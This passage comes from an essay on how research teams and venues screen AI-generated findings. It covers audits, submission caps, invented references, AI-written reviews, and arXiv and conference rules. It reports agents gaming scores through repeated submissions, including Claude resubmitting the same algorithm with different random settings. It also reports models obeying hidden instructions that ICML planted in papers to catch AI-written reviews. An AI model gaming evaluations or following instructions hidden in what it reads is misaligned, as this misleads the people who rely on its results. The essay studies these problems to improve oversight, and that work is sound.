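For proposals and other fuzzy findings, Baig and colleagues' results support having two people score a finding alone, discuss it and then state their confidence. Discussion without the confidence ratings improved nothing. Relying on those ratings leaves few usable verdicts, since only 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion (18%) came with strong confidence. A team that works this way has to treat most of its verdicts as undecided and choose among those findings by some other rule, such as the resources a trial would take.

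Paired review takes a lot of time, so it makes most sense where a mistake would have serious consequences. Two people who each spend ten minutes on 200 findings use 67 of the team's 400 hours. That leaves time for about 33 full checks instead of 40, in exchange for what may be a better choice of findings to check. For scored methods, the team can already choose by score, so the seven extra checks are probably more useful.

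Random audits are the remedy for the mistaken impressions at Arcadia. A researcher who thinks a run went well will not look hard for cheating, and one who thinks it went badly will not look for good work, so neither impression should determine what they read. The sample has to be fairly large. If 10 of 200 submissions are lottery tickets like those in the first task, a reviewer who reads 10 at random has a 41% chance of drawing at least one, and a reviewer who reads 30 has an 81% chance. The reviewer may still not recognize it, because a near-duplicate looks normal by itself. It's better to pick an agent at random and read several consecutive submissions in order.

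The evidence for capping submissions is mixed. Wen and colleagues' agents stopped gaming the score only when the limit was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours. One reader of Arcadia's report had allowed Claude 20 submissions on an image-processing task and told it that only a separate hidden test counted. Claude used the last 13 to submit the same algorithm with different random settings. If a cap is too loose, agents still have many chances to get a high score by luck, but a very tight cap deprives them of the feedback that makes them productive.

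A cap on what agents send to people avoids this trade-off, because the agents can still experiment freely. If each of five agents may forward two findings per run, a run produces ten for review, and 400 hours are enough to check four runs in full. Stenberg did much the same with the 45 reports he received in November, filing them one at a time over several days to soften the effect on his team. However, a cap lets the agents decide what people see, and an agent that forwards its two highest-scoring findings will tend to forward its luckiest ones. To counter this, the team can reserve a few places for submissions drawn at random.

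Reviewers also lose time to bad writing. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and explain everything several times. He asks reporters to begin with a few sentences of their own, because he thinks anyone who can't write them hasn't understood the flaw. He also wants a proposed patch and a program that triggers the flaw. An agent can supply both, but it can't vouch for its own understanding in the way a person can. A reader of Arcadia's report suggested a possible substitute, in which the research agent submits only written instructions, a second agent builds the solution from them, and the hidden test scores the result. Instructions that another agent can follow should be clear enough for a person to follow too, though agents could come to share a shorthand that people don't understand.

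## Are wrong findings corrected after publication?

A team that cannot check everything may hope that other researchers will find the errors it misses. If they find them soon after publication, the team can screen less strictly and lose little. But an error that lasts for years while other work builds on it wastes far more work than it did at first.

### How one error spreads

An agent or a person posts a wrong finding, and others cite it after reading the summary. Search tools index it, so it appears when someone asks an agent to survey the literature. Chen and colleagues' agents share a survey, and one wrong sentence in it can influence every method the agents try. Other teams then build on the results, and future language models train on the papers.

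Suppose a published finding contains an error, and the number of findings that contain it grows by 25% each month. After a year, about 14 other findings have inherited the error (1.25¹² ≈ 14.6, counting the original). If agents double the growth rate to 50%, about 129 others have inherited it after a year. If someone notices the error after three months at this faster rate, only about 2 others have inherited it.

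Building on a finding also tests it. If each new use has a 2% chance of revealing an error, an average of about 50 findings will use the flawed one before anyone notices, regardless of how fast research is, because faster research also brings the correction sooner. But some errors come to light only when an outsider looks for them, and faster research then means that more findings rely on the error before it is corrected.

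Alignment research inherited an error of this kind in 2020. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in a position paper on how machine-learning conferences handle mistakes, trace it to OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. That paper used best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. It gave an exact formula for how far this moves the model from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

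KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Later studies relied on the formula, including work on what happens when a model optimises an imperfect reward too hard. About four years later, theorists showed that the formula gives an upper bound, which can be far too high. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true value is 0, but the formula gives 0.64. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had redone the earlier studies with the correct value, so it is unclear how much the error mattered, if at all.

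### References to papers that do not exist

Wrong claims in the literature are hard to count, but invented references are easier to identify because a cited paper either exists or does not. The number of invented references therefore gives a rough idea of how much unchecked AI output gets through each stage of publication.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against scholarly databases. Some real references never match a database entry, so the team used the share of unmatched references before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, the main site where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, its counterpart for social science. The team estimates that the four collections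 it studied gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

An estimated 79% of the invented references in arXiv submissions passed moderation. Zhao and colleagues also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85% of the invented references remained.

The same thing happens at the main AI conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports a scan of papers from a leading machine-learning conference, done for a company that sells detection software. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examines three conferences on language processing, and *GhostCite* (2026) covers six years of papers from several venues.

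| Study | Papers checked | Papers with a confirmed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from 2025 | 51 (1.1%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 7,236 from 2024 | 20 (0.28%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 from 2025 | 275 (2.59%) |
| *GhostCite* | 56,381 from 2020 to 2025 | 604 (1.07%) |

The true figures are probably higher. Shmatko and colleagues found hundreds of invented references but listed only 100 that they had confirmed. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) uses a different definition and an automatic checker, and estimates that about one in twenty papers at the same conference has at least two invented references. Medicine shows a similar rise from a lower level. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of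 every 277 in early 2026.

Automatic checks are cheap, but most of their alarms are false. Russinovich and colleagues' program costs about 4 cents a paper, or roughly $1,600 for a month of arXiv submissions, and someone then has to confirm the results. Sakai and colleagues inspected 2,950 suspicious papers by hand and confirmed only 295 (10%). Most of the false alarms arose because software had misread titles. For *GhostCite*, reviewers confirmed 29% of the flagged citations. When Sakai's team looked only at papers with four or more suspicious references, 77% of the suspicions were right, but this rule would have found just 59 of the 295 papers.

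An invented reference rarely makes a paper's main claim false, and reviewers seldom look up references, so missing one does not prove that they would also miss a wrong conclusion. But invented references are among the easiest errors to verify. Zhao and colleagues point out that papers more often cite a real source for something it doesn't say, and no reliable method detects that yet. Invented references also make later checks harder. Google Scholar now lists some of them because other papers cite them, so an author who looks one up may conclude that it exists.

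### AI-written reviews and formulaic papers

Peer review is the usual defence against errors, but AI now writes part of it. The detection company Pangram classified 15,899 of the reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference (21%) as fully AI-generated. When tested on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, its detector misclassified about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which used a different detector, classified 5% of the reviews of a sample of about 600 papers as fully AI-generated, while Pangram's method classified 24% that way. Most of the gap comes from reviews that *Sem-Detect* classified as human work polished by AI. Both methods classified only a minority of the reviews as purely human, 34% in one case and 44% in the other.

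*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct method that the organisers of ICML 2026 used. They hid an instruction in each submitted paper for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person would almost never use both by chance. In tests, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

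They found 795 AI-assisted reviews by 506 people who had explicitly agreed not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of those reviewers. The 795 were about 1% of all reviews. This is a minimum, because the method catches only careless copying and covered only reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. In The Transmitter (2026), the researcher Atito objected that such traps put too much blame on reviewers, who are only the visible point of failure.

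AI-written reviews are a particular problem when AI also wrote the paper. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers research on the inner workings of neural networks, is one of the venues closest to alignment research. In 2026 its chairs found 24 papers that, according to Pangram's detector, were heavily AI-generated and had received both a human and an AI-written review. The AI-written reviews scored these papers 1.38 points higher on average than the human reviews did. The sample is small, but the result fits the earlier evidence of AI reviewers accepting fabricated papers.

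The workshop's submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Some of the growth is useful research, but AI also makes it easy to produce near-identical papers from one dataset.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers that each linked one factor to one illness in the same American health survey. Researchers published about four such papers a year until 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. If many teams each test one of hundreds of possible links, some will look real by chance. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this in 28 papers on depression, only 13 of the results remained statistically significant. A reviewer reading one of these papers cannot see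 how many other links researchers tested, so each paper can look sound.

### Two corrections

In November 2023 a team at Berkeley reported in *Nature* that its robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic materials in 17 days. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and a machine-learning model identified the products from X-ray patterns. Within days Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the identifications. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and several colleagues then reanalysed the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They posted their critique in January 2024, and *PRX Energy* published it that March.

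The most common mistake was that the A-Lab's software modelled each element as having its own fixed positions in the crystal. In many of the samples, two elements probably shared positions at random, which would make those samples known compounds. Running the robots again would have produced the same powders and the same X-ray patterns, because the error was in the interpretation. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but maintained that the A-Lab had shown what autonomous synthesis could do.

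A correction in alignment research took longer. In December 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method tries to read from a model's internal activity whether the model takes a statement to be true. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one that answers yes and one that answers no. A small classifier called a probe gives them probabilities p and q of being true, and training minimises

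(p + q − 1)² + [min(p, q)]²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from settling on 50% for both. Nobody has to supply the right answers, so the method seemed to offer a way to learn what a model represents as true even when people don't know the answer. On average, it was 4% more accurate than prompting the models directly.

In March 2023 Fabien Roger reported that probes with random settings reached 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, so the training added less than it had seemed to. That December Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that a probe can satisfy both terms of the formula perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. In one experiment they added one of two irrelevant words to each question, and the probe often learned to tell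 the words apart instead of telling true from false. The original accuracy figures still stood, but a low score on the formula does not show that a probe has found the model's beliefs.

A detailed critique of the A-Lab claim appeared after about six weeks. The first serious doubts about the claim about beliefs appeared after three months, and the proof against it after a year. In both cases, specialists outside the original team found the problem, which they could do because the X-ray patterns, code and models were available. Both claims were also famous, whereas ordinary findings attract few critics and those that a laboratory keeps to itself attract none.

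### What happens to the correction

Even a good critique may not reach the people who rely on the original. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no way to attach a correction to a published paper and cannot make its authors withdraw it. One well-known critique of a paper on why small changes to an image can fool a classifier has 2% as many citations as that paper. In another case, a researcher found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned rival, but he reported this only on social media because he thought the field would not value a paper about it.

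Social scientists have measured how often published findings fail to replicate for longer. The newest large replication effort, the SCORE project, published its main results in 2026. Its teams tested claims from 164 papers with new data or participants, and about half of the papers replicated. A 2018 project repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 (62%) replicated. In the 2015 project that made the problem famous, 36% of the positive results from psychology journals replicated.

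A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false, but these rates make the assumption that half of the agents' findings are flawed look less exceptional. Human researchers have worked with similar odds for decades, but their experience with correction is not encouraging. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Gneezy followed papers from the 2015 and 2018 projects and from a similar one in economics. Only 12% of the citations made after a paper failed to replicate mentioned the failure.

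### Current rules

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year, as Gault (2026) recounts. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May it announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they have not checked, and since October each person may submit two papers a month.

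The ban requires what arXiv's scientific director, quoted in CERN Courier (2026), calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as invented references or a model's leftover comments to the author. Tay, a librarian, says that after the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's work before arXiv will. The research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that anyone can police this at arXiv's scale. The monthly limit is easier to enforce, though telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blog, notes that it applies only to the person who submits, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap, and after two months it is too early to know whether it has improved the papers that get through.

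Conferences differ in how they treat AI use in papers. ICLR allows AI assistance but rejects papers that used it extensively without disclosure. NeurIPS 2026 required submissions to its position paper track to be substantially human-written. It rejected 178 of the 969 submissions (18.4%) based on Pangram's AI-text detector and requested proof of the authors' own work for another 123. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives each author a yearly quota, enough for two solo papers or nine papers with nine authors each, and doubles it for active reviewers. LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment work first appears, told authors in 2025 not to post AI text that they had barely edited.

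Most of these rules deal with how authors write or how much they submit, and do little to establish whether a finding is true. Style is still some evidence of quality. At the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, heavily AI-written papers were accepted much less often, and over 90% of the papers that reviewers rated highest contained little AI text. However, reviewers may also have marked papers down for the prose itself.

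### Labels, logs and separate venues

Labelling AI-made findings would let readers and search agents treat them with more caution. But authors have little reason to label their work honestly if the label gets it rejected. NeurIPS rejected 22 position papers that appeared to be at least half AI-written but whose authors had denied using AI or left the question blank. A label that lists the checks a finding has passed would be more useful than one that only names the tool, because authors would also gain from it. Agents surveying the literature could then leave out findings that nobody has re-run.

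Full logs help more than labels, since AI auditors were much better at detecting hidden faults when they had the code and logs. The chairs of the NeurIPS track asked for similar records of the writing. Authors who appeal must supply versions of the paper from before and after the AI edits and show that the AI added no substance of its own. The chairs expect such records to become standard. These records show who wrote the argument but not whether it is right, so for an experiment the record of runs matters more. That record should include the failures, which also helps other teams avoid repeating them.

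Registering a claim before the results exist is the safeguard with the best evidence from human science. In a registered report, a journal accepts a study based on its plan, whatever the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 such reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 44% of the registered reports, compared with 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but it is too large to ignore. Agents can register a plan with almost no effort, as they do with the frozen write-ups in Chen and colleagues' system. Registration can't detect a bad measure, because the plan would include the same measure.

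A separate venue for AI-made research would spare volunteer reviewers and let people who want such work find it, but its errors would still spread unless search tools kept the two literatures apart. Schaeffer and colleagues propose a different kind of venue, a conference track for refutations and critiques with the same prestige as ordinary papers. This would address a cause of slow correction by giving people credit for publishing the errors they find. Critics would also have more time than the few weeks conference reviewers get.

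### Good work that strict gates keep out

Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv's limit of two submissions a month ties the pace of science to the time its volunteer moderators can spare. Someone who works with agents and automated equipment may now go from a question to a result in days, and rejected submissions count towards the limit. In the running example, the team produces 100 sound findings a month, but one person could post only 24 papers a year from that work. The team could combine related findings, which might make the papers better, but it would probably leave out negative results and replications first.

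Screening papers by their authors' records has a similar drawback. Zhao and colleagues found that arXiv papers with invented references had senior authors who had published 62% fewer earlier papers than comparable authors. An endorsement rule therefore stops more bad papers than a random rule would, but it also stops careful newcomers. Detectors of AI text make few mistakes about style, but they flag sound papers written in AI prose just as they flag bad ones. The 178 rejected position papers never reached reviewers, so their quality is unknown.

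Open submission also delays good work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors takes up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, and that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. How strictly to screen papers depends on what readers do with them. If someone will try out an idea in an afternoon, light screening followed by later correction does little harm. A safety assessment that has to be right the first time needs stricter screening, because an outsider might take a year to find a flaw.

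A laboratory can correct its findings faster than the public literature is corrected if it records which findings depend on which. When a check fails, it can notify everyone who used the result, remove it from the survey its agents read, and rerun the work that relied on it. In the example at the faster pace, that means 2 findings after three months and 129 after a year.
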